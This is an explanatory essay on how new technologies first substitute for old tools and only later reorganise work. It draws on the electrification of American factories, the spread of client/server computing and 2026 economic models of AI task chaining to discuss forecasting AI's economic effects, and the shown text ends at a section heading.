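# New technologies replace old tools first and reorganise work later: what this means for forecasting the effects of advanced AI

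## The pattern and the question it raises for forecasters

People usually start by using a new technology mainly to do existing tasks within existing ways of working, which saves some time or money. This is the substitution phase. Later, sometimes decades later, they find uses that were impossible with the old tool and reorganise their work around the technology, which is the innovation phase. Economists and historians have described this sequence for steam, electric motors and computers, and they now disagree about whether AI will follow it and how fast.

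Thomas Malone and John Rockart, management researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described the pattern in 1991, using transport as their example. In their account, the first-order effect of trains and cars was that people at first rode in them instead of in horse-drawn carriages. The second-order effect was that people then travelled more, because travel had become cheap and convenient. The third-order effect was the eventual arrival of new structures, such as distant suburbs and shopping malls, that make sense only where nearly everyone can travel cheaply.

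Malone and Rockart expected computers to do for coordination what cars had done for travel. Coordination here means the messages, approvals and schedules through which people fit their work together. Banks and insurers had already substituted automated systems for large numbers of back-office clerks. Malone and Rockart thought cheaper coordination would then lead firms to do more of it, and eventually to adopt forms of organisation that had cost too much before, such as shifting project teams with few fixed lines of command. They even imagined electronic marketplaces that could assemble thousands of freelancers overnight for a job lasting a few days.

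Their evidence for the second-order effect came from a firm in which a computer conferencing system had helped to remove a layer of middle managers. Several years later the firm had created almost as many new posts at the same grade, but these were for specialists on the central staff and went to different people. *Cognitive Science and Organizational Design* (Crowston, Malone and Lin, 1986) had described the case in more detail, and its account shows that the reorganisation came before the conferencing system, although the plan had counted on computers from the start. The managers ran pay and benefits at a large electronics manufacturer. After two divisions merged in 1982, the head of the combined staff decided that the managers between headquarters and 18 sites cost too much and kept policy makers from hearing about problems. The company moved them to other jobs in the summer of 1983 and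 introduced the conferencing system that autumn to take over part of their work.

The company removed some middle-management posts, but the total number of managers did not fall. One manager said that the work had become more complex and was done better, and doubted that anyone would have tackled some of it a few years before. Crowston and colleagues concluded that technology makes it possible to do without middle managers, but that a firm reduces the total only when it is also short of money. This is one department in one company, reconstructed largely from interviews, so it cannot show how common this outcome is. Still, it only partly fits a kind of forecast that was already old in 1986. Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler had predicted in 1958 that computers would sharply reduce the number of middle managers.

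### Why users have to invent too

Few inventions have had consequences as large as the car's. Economists call an invention a general-purpose technology if many sectors use it, it keeps improving, and it prompts further inventions in those sectors. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave the standard definition in 1995, and Bresnahan later repeated the three conditions in a chapter on how inventors come to make reusable inventions.

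Much of the waiting comes from the last condition. Before users benefit, they must invent some things themselves, such as new processes and job designs, which economists call co-invention. Bresnahan and Greenstein (1996) examined it in *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers*, which studies the move from mainframes to client/server computing. In the 1980s large American organisations ran their accounts, payrolls and reservations on mainframes, big central computers that were hard to use and harder to change. Client/server computing was meant to split the work between personal computers on people's desks and more powerful machines, the servers, on a network. Prototypes existed by the late 1980s. Mainframe makers' sales, profits and market value soon fell, and technologists confidently expected customers to switch quickly.

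Bresnahan and Greenstein followed 12,545 computing establishments, close to 60 per cent of the large-system users in the United States, from the end of 1988 to the end of 1994. Server capacity in corporate data centres grew fast, but mainframe capacity also kept growing during the early switch to servers, at a slower rate than before.

Organisations with the most complex systems had the most problems with them, so they should have switched first if the size of the benefit decided the order. They also had the most to redesign, from job definitions to dealings with suppliers, so they should have switched last if the cost of co-invention decided it. The evidence favoured co-invention costs. It also went against the popular claims that the switch was slow because vendors had locked in their customers or because in-house computer departments were obstructing change. The data end while the switch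 was still under way, so they are better evidence of why it was slow than of how long it took in full.

Diffusion is both the spread of a technology across firms and people and its deepening use within them. Simple surveys can miss the deeper use, because a company that had moved one minor program to a server and a company that had rebuilt its whole order system would both count as adopters.

Economists often look for the eventual pay-off in total factor productivity, which is output relative to the combined labour and capital used to make it. Its growth is what remains after subtracting the contribution of those inputs:

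growth in total factor productivity = growth in output − *a* × growth in capital − (1 − *a*) × growth in labour

Here *a* is the share of income that goes to capital. Suppose output grows by 4 per cent, capital by 3 per cent and labour by 1.5 per cent, and capital's share is one third. Capital and labour then each account for one percentage point of the growth, which leaves two points for total factor productivity. This result depends on measuring each term accurately, and co-invention is hard to measure. Much of it is intangible investment, meaning spending on things such as training, process redesign and data that accounts mostly do not record as capital. This causes the productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity understates true productivity while firms build intangible capital and overstates it later.

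### Three stages for AI

In *From Augmentation to Reconstruction*, Rothschild, Hofman and colleagues at Microsoft Research (2026) adapt the pattern to AI. They argue that the promised disruption has yet to arrive for most people, mainly because organisations use AI to speed up tasks inside workflows designed before it existed. A workflow is a sequence of connected steps that together produce one result. Their three stages are augmentation, automation and reconstruction, and shopping is the clearest example of how they differ.

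In augmentation, a person does a step with AI help and checks the result. The AI drafts a shopping list or summarises reviews, and the shopper still browses, compares and decides. In automation, AI completes a step without a person doing or checking it. The shopper asks for the usual groceries, or for a flight under $500, and the AI handles the websites, which are still designed to catch a human eye. Reconstruction changes the market around the shopper. A personal AI agent keeps track of what its owner needs and queries the agents of many sellers. It negotiates price and terms, then either makes the purchase or passes the decision back to its owner. Sellers have less reason to compete for attention and more reason to publish prices and conditions in machine-readable form.

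Automation and reconstruction can look alike to the shopper, who does little in either case, but reconstruction also changes the rest of the workflow. Augmentation and automation within an unchanged workflow belong to the substitution phase, and reconstruction belongs to the innovation phase.

Rothschild and colleagues say that an organisation may be in several stages at once, and they name coding as one of the first fields where parts of reconstruction have appeared. A company could have rebuilt its software team around AI agents while its legal department uses AI only to tidy up letters. The question of which phase AI is in therefore has no single answer, and a sensible reply names the activity and roughly how much of it has changed. The boundary between augmentation and automation is also blurred. In their example of automated coding, developers delegate well-defined tasks but keep oversight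 of every part of the work.

This scheme has no separate stage for Malone and Rockart's second-order effect, in which people end up wanting more of something once it becomes cheap. Rothschild and colleagues follow only who performs each step and how the steps fit together. Leaving out demand is a serious omission for anyone forecasting employment, as the example of the electronics manufacturer's managers suggests.

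The paper is a perspective piece, and the reconstructed arrangements it describes mostly do not exist yet. It argues that competition will bring reconstruction anyway, because sooner or later a newcomer without old systems to protect, or a group of firms acting together, will show that a rebuilt workflow is better, and other firms will have to follow. This is plausible, but the paper does not give a date for it.

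### Four dates that forecasts confuse

Suppose someone forecasts that AI will transform accountancy by 2030. This might mean that by then an AI system will be able to keep a company's books as well as a trained accountant, or that accountants will have started using such a system. A stronger reading is that firms will have reorganised the work, for instance by dropping the monthly closing of the books because the accounts are always up to date. The forecast might also be about consequences, such as lower fees, fewer trainees and a visible rise in the industry's productivity. Capability, use, reorganisation and effects can each have a different date, and a forecaster could be right about the first and decades out on the last.

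The delay is the time between a capability becoming available and a particular economic or social effect. A delay of twenty years means little unless the effect is named.

Arvind Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on work with Sayash Kapoor, divides the stages slightly differently. He adds a product stage between the method and its first users. Large language models are the method, an AI code editor is a product, individuals making simple apps with AI are early adoption, and extreme personalisation of software is his example of adaptation. The extra stage matters because, as he points out, evaluating a model does not show whether products built on it are useful. Benchmark scores therefore provide very little evidence about anything beyond the capability date.

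The events also do not always happen in this order. The electronics manufacturer reorganised shortly before its conferencing system arrived, and mainframe makers lost market value while most of their customers were still deciding what to do. Share prices move on expectations, so a fall is poor evidence that work has changed.

The effect date is also hard to establish, because a change can happen well before it appears in any statistic. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, summarise a paper by Diane Coyle and John Poquiz on this problem. Gross domestic product, the standard measure of an economy's output, misses free digital goods and improvements in the quality of personalised services, which may be among the main things AI supplies.

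The timing of social effects is even harder to forecast, because people often fail to foresee what kind of effect to look for. Kiesler (1986), in *The hidden messages in computer networks*, recalled that all but six of the roughly 300 listings in Pittsburgh's telephone directory a century earlier were business numbers. Managers expected to use the telephone to send orders to their staff, but employees used it to talk back, and by the 1980s people made more social and personal calls than business ones. (Kiesler also described three orders of effects, but she meant intended efficiency gains, temporary adjustment problems, and lasting social changes that nobody had intended.) Her history is a handful of well-chosen anecdotes, but it suggests that a forecaster in the 1880s could have correctly predicted the spread of the telephone and still missed most of what people would use it for.

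### Transformative AI and the forecasting question

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy or society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. This definition, based on effects, comes from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which adopted it in 2016 and later complained that most people took the term to mean something much smaller. The organisation charted six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history, and the change that followed the Industrial Revolution dwarfed the effects of the Black Death and both world wars. Other writers use the word for smaller changes. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) gives the examples of consultants, who use it for changes in business, and of writers who use it for AI surveillance that strengthens authoritarian governments. The paper describes such effects as far short of an industrial revolution.

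A more troublesome ambiguity within the economics literature is whether "transformative AI" refers to a capability or to its effects. For the conference behind their volume, Agrawal and colleagues asked contributors to assume that transformative AI already exists and to work out what follows. One description they offered was Dario Amodei's "country of geniuses in a data center", millions of systems that match or surpass the brightest people in nearly every field and work ten to a hundred times faster. Because this describes a capability, transformative AI in this sense could arrive and leave the economy much the same the next day. If it is defined by its effects, nobody could be sure it had arrived until those effects were under way.

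Open Philanthropy allowed for this gap in its 2016 forecast, which gave at least a 10 per cent chance that someone would develop transformative AI by 2036. A footnote explains that the impact could still lie ahead in 2036, with developments in AI having more or less "locked in" the outcome. Open Philanthropy compares this with 1810, when most results of the Industrial Revolution lay ahead but may already have been all but certain. Such a forecast could come true in a year when the statistics look ordinary, which makes it very hard to score.

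As of December 2026, the strongest AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has helped settle long-standing open problems in mathematics. More than a billion people use AI. So for a large and growing set of tasks, AI is already capable of doing the work and people have already started using it.

The timing of the reorganisation and its effects is still disputed. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025), in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, list the dynamics of the transition among nine large problems that economists have yet to solve. The same three helped to organise a public statement, reported in Forbes (2026), which says that AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years. It also says that AI could bring a transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution in a vastly shorter time, but does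 not specify how many years this economic change would take.

There are reasons to expect a delay between an AI capability and its effects. In one model from the volume that Agrawal and colleagues introduce, managers waste much of a sudden supply of machine genius in the short run because they built their workflows to avoid problems that need a genius. In the long run they adjust. In another chapter, Ben Jones argues that even unlimited machine intelligence would be held up by physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption. As the introduction presents them, neither argument establishes whether the delay would be three years or thirty. The question for forecasters is how long after a capability arrives to expect a given effect, and whether AI can itself speed up the reorganising that took users of earlier technologies so long.

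## How electric motors replaced steam in factories, and when output rose

Economists who expect a long delay between a capability and its effects often cite the electrification of American factories. Thomas Edison began selling electricity in 1882, and manufacturers probably first drove machinery with an electric motor in 1883, but manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s. In *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* (1982), Warren Devine used engineering journals of the period to trace what happened in between. He describes four ways of getting power to machines, the last of which brought most of the benefit.

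### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

In a typical factory of 1880, a steam engine or water wheel turned metal shafts about three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts connected these line shafts to shorter shafts, and more belts ran down from those to the machines. Under this system, called direct drive, owners had to set their machines in rows parallel to the shafts, whatever the order of the work. All the shafts turned from morning to night even if only one machine was in use, and friction in them used between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. If the engine broke down, the whole factory could stop. In buildings with several floors, the belts passed through holes in the ceilings, which helped fires spread.

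The first factories to use electric power replaced only the steam engine, connecting a motor to the existing shafts in an arrangement called electric line shaft drive. At the Ponemah textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, the motors stood in the basement near the engines they had replaced, and one motor drove 1,200 looms.

This could save money in two situations. A small workshop could save by buying power from a central station, because small steam engines burned 7 to 10 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, while very large ones needed as little as 1.5 pounds. In 1891 the engineer Louis Bell calculated that the daily wage of a small engine's attendant would pay for five horsepower of electricity. A mill could also use cheap water power from a distance, as Ponemah did with a dam upriver. Printers and textile makers also valued the cleanliness and steady speed of electric power. But the shafts,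 belts and rows of machines stayed where they were, and one shoe factory in Maine still worked this way in 1962.

In the early 1890s some manufacturers began to use group drive, in which each of several motors drove a group of machines through its own short shaft. General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, probably the first large example, had 43 motors turning 5,260 feet of shafting, or about 120 feet per motor. Managers could now save power by switching off a group that had no work. Even the busiest tools stood idle for at least a quarter of working hours, according to F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University. The Morris Safe Company estimated that its new plant with group drive burned 20 to 25 per cent less coal than its old one.

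Group drive also gave architects and managers more freedom. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory with workshops in six wings at right angles to the main building, a layout that would have been very hard to drive by belts from a central shaft. Other firms grouped related machines in specialised departments. Because they no longer needed belt holes in the walls and floors, many paid less for fire insurance. But group drive still used overhead shafts and belts, which wasted power. In one test on seven lathes and a grindstone, turning the shafts took between 56 and 88 per cent of the power, depending on how many tools were running.

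Unit drive gave each machine its own motor, which eliminated the shafts. The engineer H. C. Spaulding pointed out in 1891 that a printing house could already work this way, and by 1899 the US Government Printing Office was doing so. In a test there with all 13 presses running, unit drive used 12 per cent less electricity per impression than group drive. With only five running, it used over 40 per cent less, because under group drive the shafts kept turning for the idle presses too.

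Fuel or purchased electricity usually made up only 0.5 to 3 per cent of a product's cost. The whole cost of driving machinery, including the equipment and its upkeep, was certainly less than 10 per cent and probably nearer 5 per cent. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had needed several times as much power as shafts and belts.

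Unit drive, in which each machine had its own electric motor, raised output. Factories could arrange machines in the order of the work, so materials travelled less. Cranes could move freely under a clear ceiling, and workers could take portable power tools to a large workpiece instead of hauling it to a machine. Belts no longer slipped, so machines ran at steadier speeds. The rooms were lighter and cleaner. A growing firm could also add a department without rehanging its shafts. The historian Ethan Kapstein considers this the main reason the Scovill Manufacturing Company in Connecticut switched to unit drive.

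The Government Printing Office reported 15 per cent more output from its pressroom, and a cotton company in Rhode Island reported more than 25 per cent. Crocker thought gains of 20 or 30 per cent were common with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. These figures come mostly from talks at engineering societies by people who had already chosen electricity, and manufacturers with disappointing results had less reason to give a talk. The figures are good evidence that large gains were possible, but they are not a reliable estimate of the average gain.

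Electric line shaft drive belongs to the substitution phase, and unit drive in a factory with a new layout belongs to the innovation phase. Group drive could belong to either, because some firms added motors to an old building while others, like Keating, designed a new building around them.

### When the motors arrived and when output rose

Stanford economic historian Paul David drew economists' attention to this history in 1990 with a short paper, "The Dynamo and the Computer" (a dynamo is an electric generator). In History News Network's retelling of its argument, steam factories had many floors stacked around a central engine, and in 1900, two decades after the first generating stations, an observer would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient. In the paper's longer version, *Computer And Dynamo*, David (1989) remarked that people in 1900 might well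 have said that dynamos could be seen "everywhere but in the economic statistics", adapting economist Robert Solow's 1987 complaint about computers.

Devine's figures suggest that 1900 is not really the puzzling year. The last three columns below are index numbers, with 1879 set at 100.

| Year | Electric motors' share of factory power capacity | Power capacity per unit of capital | Output per hour of labour | Output per unit of capital |
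|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3% | 74.0 | 126.8 | 77.5 |
| 1899 | 5% | 74.9 | 146.2 | 69.9 |
| 1909 | 25% | 76.0 | 166.5 | 59.4 |
| 1919 | 53% | 70.5 | 186.6 | 48.9 |
| 1929 | 78% | 96.2 | 321.5 | 74.5 |

In 1899 electric motors supplied only about 5 per cent of factory power, too little to be expected to have much effect on national statistics. Over the next twenty years their share rose to 53 per cent, yet output per hour grew more slowly than in the twenty years before 1899, and output per unit of capital fell by almost a third. Then, in the 1920s, output per hour rose by 72 per cent and output per unit of capital by 52 per cent.

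The share of power is a poor measure of reorganisation, because a large motor turning the old line shafts counts the same as a hundred small ones on separate machines. Nobody collected comprehensive data on which drive system factories used, but the column for power per unit of capital is a useful clue. It was flat until 1919 and then rose by 36 per cent in ten years. Devine attributes this mainly to unit drive, which needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive for the same machines. A group-drive motor only had to meet the average load, but each unit-drive motor had to handle the heaviest work its own machine would do. Some of the rise occurred because factories had less need to invest in generating equipment once they could buy electricity.

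Devine also infers the date of the switch to individual motors from debates in engineering journals, the design of new machines and the falling size of motors. Motor size is weak evidence, because the average capacity of motors running on purchased electricity fell only from 9.3 horsepower in 1919 to 8.2 in 1929, the decade in which factories are supposed to have made the switch. Still, the different kinds of evidence point to the same period.

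David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, find a similar break in manufacturing's total factor productivity, which grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades and then by more than 5 per cent a year from 1919 to 1929. War could have distorted a comparison that starts in 1919, so they also checked output per hour with the war years left out. The break remains, as output per hour grew by 1.5 per cent a year from 1899 to 1914 and by 5.1 per cent a year in the 1920s.

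### Why redesign waited

David and Wright attribute the slow adoption before the 1920s largely to old factories that were still usable. An owner could fairly easily add a motor to a building designed for steam, but to get the full benefit of unit drive he often needed a new building. This was preferably on a single storey, where materials could move in a line from one end to the other, and it could have lighter walls because it had no overhead shafts to support. But abandoning an old plant with years of service left was seldom profitable. Electricity companies found it much easier to win customers who were building new premises than firms with their own engines and generators. When investment picked up in the 1920s, many manufacturers had a chance to build new factories.

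Factories also needed a reliable supply of electricity. In 1909 they generated the power for 64 per cent of their motor capacity, but by 1919 they bought the power for 57 per cent of it. Large steam turbines had made central generation cheaper, and electric utilities had connected their networks over wide areas and largely escaped regulation by town governments. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, reports that the real price of electric power fell by only 1.3 per cent a year from 1892 to 1902, then by 6.8 per cent a year over the following decade and by 10 per cent a year from 1912 to 1920.

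The price of electricity mattered even though energy was a small part of costs, probably because a manufacturer who could buy power did not have to build a power station. Many small firms could not afford to build one, and had been renting floor space in large buildings where the landlord supplied power from a shaft. For them, the important change was that they could get electricity at all.

The machines were another obstacle. Toolmakers had always built them to run from a belt, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30 per cent of their range for individual motors. That year an engineer, F. B. Duncan, complained that there would be no lasting progress until someone designed the tool and the motor for each other. A 1928 textbook still described machines with built-in motors as a trend. Utilities also increasingly supplied alternating current, which ran cheap,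 simple motors that needed very little attention but could not easily change speed. This mattered less as manufacturers turned to specialised machines that did one job over a narrow range of speeds.

Finally, factories needed someone who knew how to use the freedom that unit drive gave them, because installing it did not automatically raise productivity. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company announced that it would lend motors to manufacturers and do the engineering and installation free of charge. Sarah Sheridan, the head of its sales department, used engineers to sell a complete system, with higher productivity as part of the offer. A supplier with enough to gain could therefore do some of the co-invention that usually falls to the customer.

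Experts had sensible reasons to disagree about the best layout. In 1895 the engineer C. E. Emery called a motor for every tool an "extreme view", because driving tools in groups required fewer motors and less total capacity, and large motors were cheaper for their power. In 1926 a General Electric engineer still recommended group drive for many uses. Unit drive, with a motor for each tool, usually cost more to install. Whether it was worth the money depended on the machine, the building and the power supply, all of which were changing, so manufacturers who kept group drive were not necessarily missing something obvious.

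### How long was the delay?

The length of the delay depends heavily on the start and end points chosen, so the table gives the number of years from three possible starting points to four possible effects. Motors reached half of factory power in about 1918, estimated by drawing a straight line between Devine's figures for 1909 and 1919.

| Starting point | Unit drive in one large printing works (by 1899) | Half of factory power (about 1918) | Start of the productivity surge (1919) | End of the surge decade (1929) |
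|---|---|---|---|---|
| First factory motor, 1883 | 16 | 35 | 36 | 46 |
| Alternating-current industrial motor on sale, 1892 | 7 | 26 | 27 | 37 |
| Utilities' generating capacity overtakes that of the rest of industry, about 1914 | — | 4 | 5 | 15 |

These figures range from 4 to 46 years, and each is a fair answer to some question. The popular figure of about forty years starts too early. Before 1885 electric motors usually had a capacity of less than one horsepower, so some of the wait was for engineers to improve the technology, not for users to reorganise. Counting from 1914 starts too late, because it leaves out two decades in which manufacturers were already learning what electric drive was good for.

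The delay is probably best measured from a date between 1885, when the first reliable motors of more than one horsepower came on the market, and 1892. Manufacturing productivity surged 27 to 34 years later. Individual organisations could move much faster, as the Government Printing Office did. A forecaster who had looked only at the best-run plants in 1900 would have predicted the direction of change correctly but expected it to show in national statistics about twenty years too early.

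David adds a piece of arithmetic which helps to explain why the surge came when it did. A cost-saving technology has its greatest effect on productivity growth only after it has passed the halfway point in its diffusion. In a simple version, each factory that adopts the technology needs a fraction *s* less input for each unit of output, and *d* is the share of output that comes from adopters. Average input per unit is then 1 − *s* × *d*, and productivity is 1 divided by that amount. It follows that:

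growth in productivity = *s* × yearly increase in *d* ÷ (1 − *s* × *d*)

If adoption follows the usual S-shaped curve, *d* rises fastest when it reaches 50 per cent. The amount in brackets keeps shrinking after that, so productivity growth peaks a little later. With a saving of one quarter, growth peaks when adopters produce about 54 per cent of output.

This would happen even if nobody reorganised anything, so the timing of the surge is not strong evidence that reorganisation caused it. The size of the surge is better evidence. If powering machinery made up less than a tenth of costs, even free power would have produced a one-off rise in productivity of no more than about 11 per cent. Total factor productivity in manufacturing rose by 76 per cent over the 1920s, according to the estimates David and Wright use, so something much larger than a saving on power must have happened.

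The surge looks too large for unit drive alone to explain. Even if every factory had changed to it during the decade and gained 30 per cent, the top of Crocker's usual range, productivity would still have had to rise by a further 35 per cent for other reasons. This calculation is rough. It may understate the effect of unit drive, because a completely new factory could have gained more than an old one with new motors. But it may also overstate the effect, because many factories had made the change before 1919 and others had still not made it by 1929.

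### What else raised output in the 1920s

David and Wright argue that the surge came from two developments with largely separate histories, electrification and a change in the labour market. More than a million Europeans a year had emigrated to the United States in the decade before 1914. The war interrupted this migration, and legislation in the early 1920s ended it. After 1920, industrial workers' hourly wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to general prices, than they had been ten years earlier. Employers became more careful about whom they hired, and workers changed jobs less often.

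Expensive labour and factory electrification reinforced each other. Because labour was expensive, employers wanted to get more from each hour of work, and new electrified factories let them do it. These factories were also easier to disrupt, which made experienced and reliable workers more valuable. Employers increasingly looked for people who had been to high school. David and Wright think employers took a high school education as a sign that someone could read instructions, handle numbers and learn one routine after another, and that the specific skills schools taught mattered little.

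Other changes in the same years may also have raised output. Henry Ford had openly promoted his assembly methods, and they spread quickly through industry. David and Wright treat these methods as part of electrification, since wires suited them better than shafts did, but they could equally be counted as a separate cause. The historian Alfred Chandler, as Devine summarises him, emphasised management. He noted that the improvement after the First World War coincided with the maturing of large companies under salaried managers, who could coordinate the flow of goods through many plants. Ford cut the time from ore at the mine to finished car from 14 days to 3.4, and much of that saving came from controlling mines, ships and railways, where factory layout makes no difference.

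The best evidence that electrification was a cause comes from comparing industries. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major branches of manufacturing, and the exception, transport equipment, had done unusually well in the previous decade. An improvement this broad is consistent with a technology that every factory could use, but equally consistent with higher wages. Stronger evidence is that output per unit of capital rose most in the industries where electric power had spread most, and this link grew stronger during the 1920s. Higher wages alone would not obviously produce that pattern. If firms had only been replacing expensive workers with machines, output per unit of capital should have fallen where output per worker rose, but the two tended to rise together. These are still simple correlations, and well-managed industries may have been quicker to electrify.

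British factories electrified later than American ones, partly because Parliament did not set up a body to build a national grid until 1926, but they had roughly caught up by the end of the 1930s. Real wages in Britain had also jumped after the First World War, much as they had in America. Total factor productivity in British manufacturing grew by 1.9 per cent a year from 1924 to 1937, compared with 0.6 per cent before 1914, and capital per unit of output fell in every branch. This improvement was similar in kind to America's but far smaller.

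Once Britain began adopting electric power, it did so faster than the United States, as countries that copy a mature technology often can, but it gained less from it. David and Wright suggest that American schools and the experience of American managers explain some of the difference. British industry had also lost export markets and was suffering from an overvalued pound, so the comparison cannot show how much each factor contributed. Still, the comparison makes it hard to believe that a given technology brings a fixed gain after a fixed number of years.

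Some critics accept the history but deny that it is relevant to later technologies. In the 1990s they objected that computers were spreading and falling in price much faster than electric motors had. David replied that the rates of spread were closer than they looked. He found that computers' share of the services of business equipment grew about 26 per cent a year from 1979 to 1997, almost exactly as fast as the share of factory power from what he called secondary motors grew from 1899 to 1914.

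This part of his reply is not convincing. The figure for computers depends on extrapolating the last five years. David also reads "secondary motors" as motors that drove tools on the factory floor, and uses them as a sign of unit drive. In Devine's figures, the term means motors running on electricity that the factory generated itself. These were larger on average than other motors, which suggests group drive. Their capacity grew by about 20 per cent a year over the same period, but their share of all factory power must have grown more slowly, because total power was growing too.

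David's reply on prices is stronger. Electricity was also slow to become cheap, but by the 1910s its real price was falling faster than one estimate of the rate for computer services around 1990. He thought the comparison showed that 1990 was too early to be disappointed with computers, but not that productivity was bound to surge or that it would follow a path like the one it took with electric power.

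## Why automating single tasks changes little until whole workflows change

A mill owner who replaced a steam engine with a motor but kept the line shafts saved some coal and changed little else. Three economic models from 2026 suggest that AI may also have small effects at first, even where it already does some tasks well. In all three, contrary to a common assumption, a firm can't decide whether to automate each task separately. The reasons are the need to check AI's work, the bottlenecks that a worker's limited time creates, and what people learn by doing tasks themselves.

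### The standard task model

Economists often describe a job as a list of tasks and ask whether a person or a machine does each one more cheaply. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2026), in *Tasks at work*, set out this model in a handbook chapter. In its simplest form the tasks are independent, meaning that giving one of them to AI does not affect how long the others take or how well people do them. The time saved is then a sum over the tasks:

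time saved = *h*₁ × *s*₁ + *h*₂ × *s*₂ + … + *h*ₙ × *s*ₙ

Suppose a worker's 40-hour week consists of 20 two-hour tasks. If AI halves the time for one task, the worker saves one hour, or 2.5 per cent of the week. If it halves the time for ten tasks, the worker saves ten hours. Each task saves the same amount of time, regardless of where it comes in the job.

Automating tasks one at a time gives little reason to expect sudden jumps in productivity. A firm hands over a task once AI does it as cheaply as a person, so the saving starts near zero and grows as AI improves. If many tasks reach that point at different times, the total saving rises smoothly, though not necessarily in a straight line. If AI does a fraction *f* of a job's hours at no cost, output per hour of human work is 1 ÷ (1 − *f*) times its old level. Output per hour doubles when AI does half the job, and is 10 times its old level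 at 90 per cent and 20 times at 95 per cent.

Economy-wide versions of the model usually treat tasks as complements, so more of one is of little use without more of the others. Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti calculate that infinite productivity in today's software tasks would raise gross domestic product by only about 2 per cent, because the remaining tasks would still limit growth (summarised in Princeton BCF, 2026). *GATE* (2025), a forecasting model of AI automation, has the same kind of bottleneck. Its default setting lets workers move freely from automated tasks to the remaining ones, and the bottleneck is tighter if they cannot.

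The standard approach can explain why automating only some tasks yields less than expected. But it leaves out the order of tasks and how they are grouped into jobs, and these may determine whether a firm automates a task.

### One check for several steps

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model production as a series of steps in a fixed order. A person can do a step manually, or AI can do it while a person writes the prompt and checks the result, which is augmentation. AI can also do several consecutive steps while a person checks only the last one, so the earlier steps are automated. Demirer and colleagues call the whole run an AI chain.

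One example is a data scientist who defines a business question, finds the data, builds the analysis, drafts a report and presents it. If AI does the middle three steps and the data scientist checks only the draft report, AI has automated finding the data and building the analysis.

Each attempt at a chain costs the worker the time needed to write a prompt and check the final step. If AI gets any step wrong, the worker has to try again. This gives:

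expected human time for a chain = *t* ÷ (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ)

Here *t* is the time for one prompt and one check, and each *q* is the probability that AI gets that step right. A longer chain needs fewer checks but fails more often.

The probability that AI gets a step right is α^*d*, where α is the general quality of AI, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *d* is the difficulty of the step. Demirer and colleagues work through a case with two steps. The first has a difficulty of 11, so AI is as likely to get it right as it is to get eleven steps of difficulty 1 right in a row. This step takes a person 6 minutes by hand, or 3.5 minutes to prompt AI and check the output. The second has a difficulty of 1 and takes 8 minutes by hand, or 4 minutes to prompt and check. (The paper gives no units, so the minutes are for illustration.) Doing both by hand takes 14 minutes.

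| AI quality (α) | AI succeeds at hard step | AI succeeds at easy step | Minutes with AI on easy step only | Minutes with both steps chained | Cheapest arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 2% | 70% | 11.7 | 289 | AI on easy step only |
| 0.90 | 31% | 90% | 10.4 | 14.2 | AI on easy step only |
| 0.95 | 57% | 95% | 10.2 | 7.4 | Chain |
| 0.99 | 90% | 99% | 10.0 | 4.5 | Chain |

The firm uses no AI when AI quality is below 0.50. It uses AI only for the easy step from there to about 0.92, and chains the two steps above that. The time needed falls by only 1.4 minutes as quality rises from 0.70 to 0.92, but by 5.8 minutes from 0.92 to 0.99. One more percentage point of quality saves about three seconds just before the switch to chaining and about 75 seconds just after it.

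When the firm switches to chaining the two steps, AI still fails at the hard one more than half the time. On its own, that step would take the worker over 8 minutes with AI and only 6 by hand. The firm hands it over anyway because nobody has to check it separately within the chain. If the firm decided on each step separately, it would keep the hard step manual until quality reached about 0.95, and at 0.99 the two steps would take 7.9 minutes instead of the 4.5 they take when chained. A turning point would therefore occur even without chaining, because the success rate on such a hard step climbs steeply as quality improves. Chaining brings the turning point forward and increases the eventual saving.

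Both arrangements take equally long at the point where the firm switches, so the total time does not drop suddenly, but the firm's gain from further improvements does change suddenly. Demirer and colleagues prove more generally that the gains from better AI diminish while the arrangement stays the same and usually jump when it changes. They liken the pattern to the productivity J-curve, although their model has no intangible investment that could go unmeasured in the accounts.

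A second example, with three steps, shows how much time the single check can save. The first step takes 25 minutes, whether a person does it or prompts AI and checks the result, and AI gets it right 95 per cent of the time. The hard and easy steps follow, and AI gets them right 30 and 90 per cent of the time. Choosing the faster method for each step separately takes 35.4 minutes, while chaining all three takes 15.6. The chain succeeds about one time in four, so the worker expects to make nearly four attempts, but each attempt takes only 4 minutes.

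This works only if a 4-minute look at the final result reveals a mistake in a first step that would take up to 25 minutes to check properly. If the check took more than about 9 minutes, chaining all three steps would take longer than handling them separately. Demirer and colleagues accept that longer chains may need longer checks, and argue that chains still save time as long as the extra checking takes less time than doing the added step on its own. That is reasonable for software with good automatic tests, but a legal opinion may have to be checked line by line. The formula also assumes that each new attempt has a fresh chance of success, but an AI system that misunderstood the question once may well misunderstand it again.

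In the long run, the firm can also redraw the boundaries between jobs. Demirer and colleagues assume that the wage for a job depends on all the skills it requires, so a university pays a professor's rate even for the minutes the professor spends wiping the board. Giving that chore to someone on a lower wage would mean interrupting the lecture to hand it over. By reducing the skill and time that tasks need, AI makes broad jobs cheaper, but it also makes handing work over cheaper, which favours narrow jobs. The model does not predict which effect will be larger.

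### Bottlenecks and the worker's time
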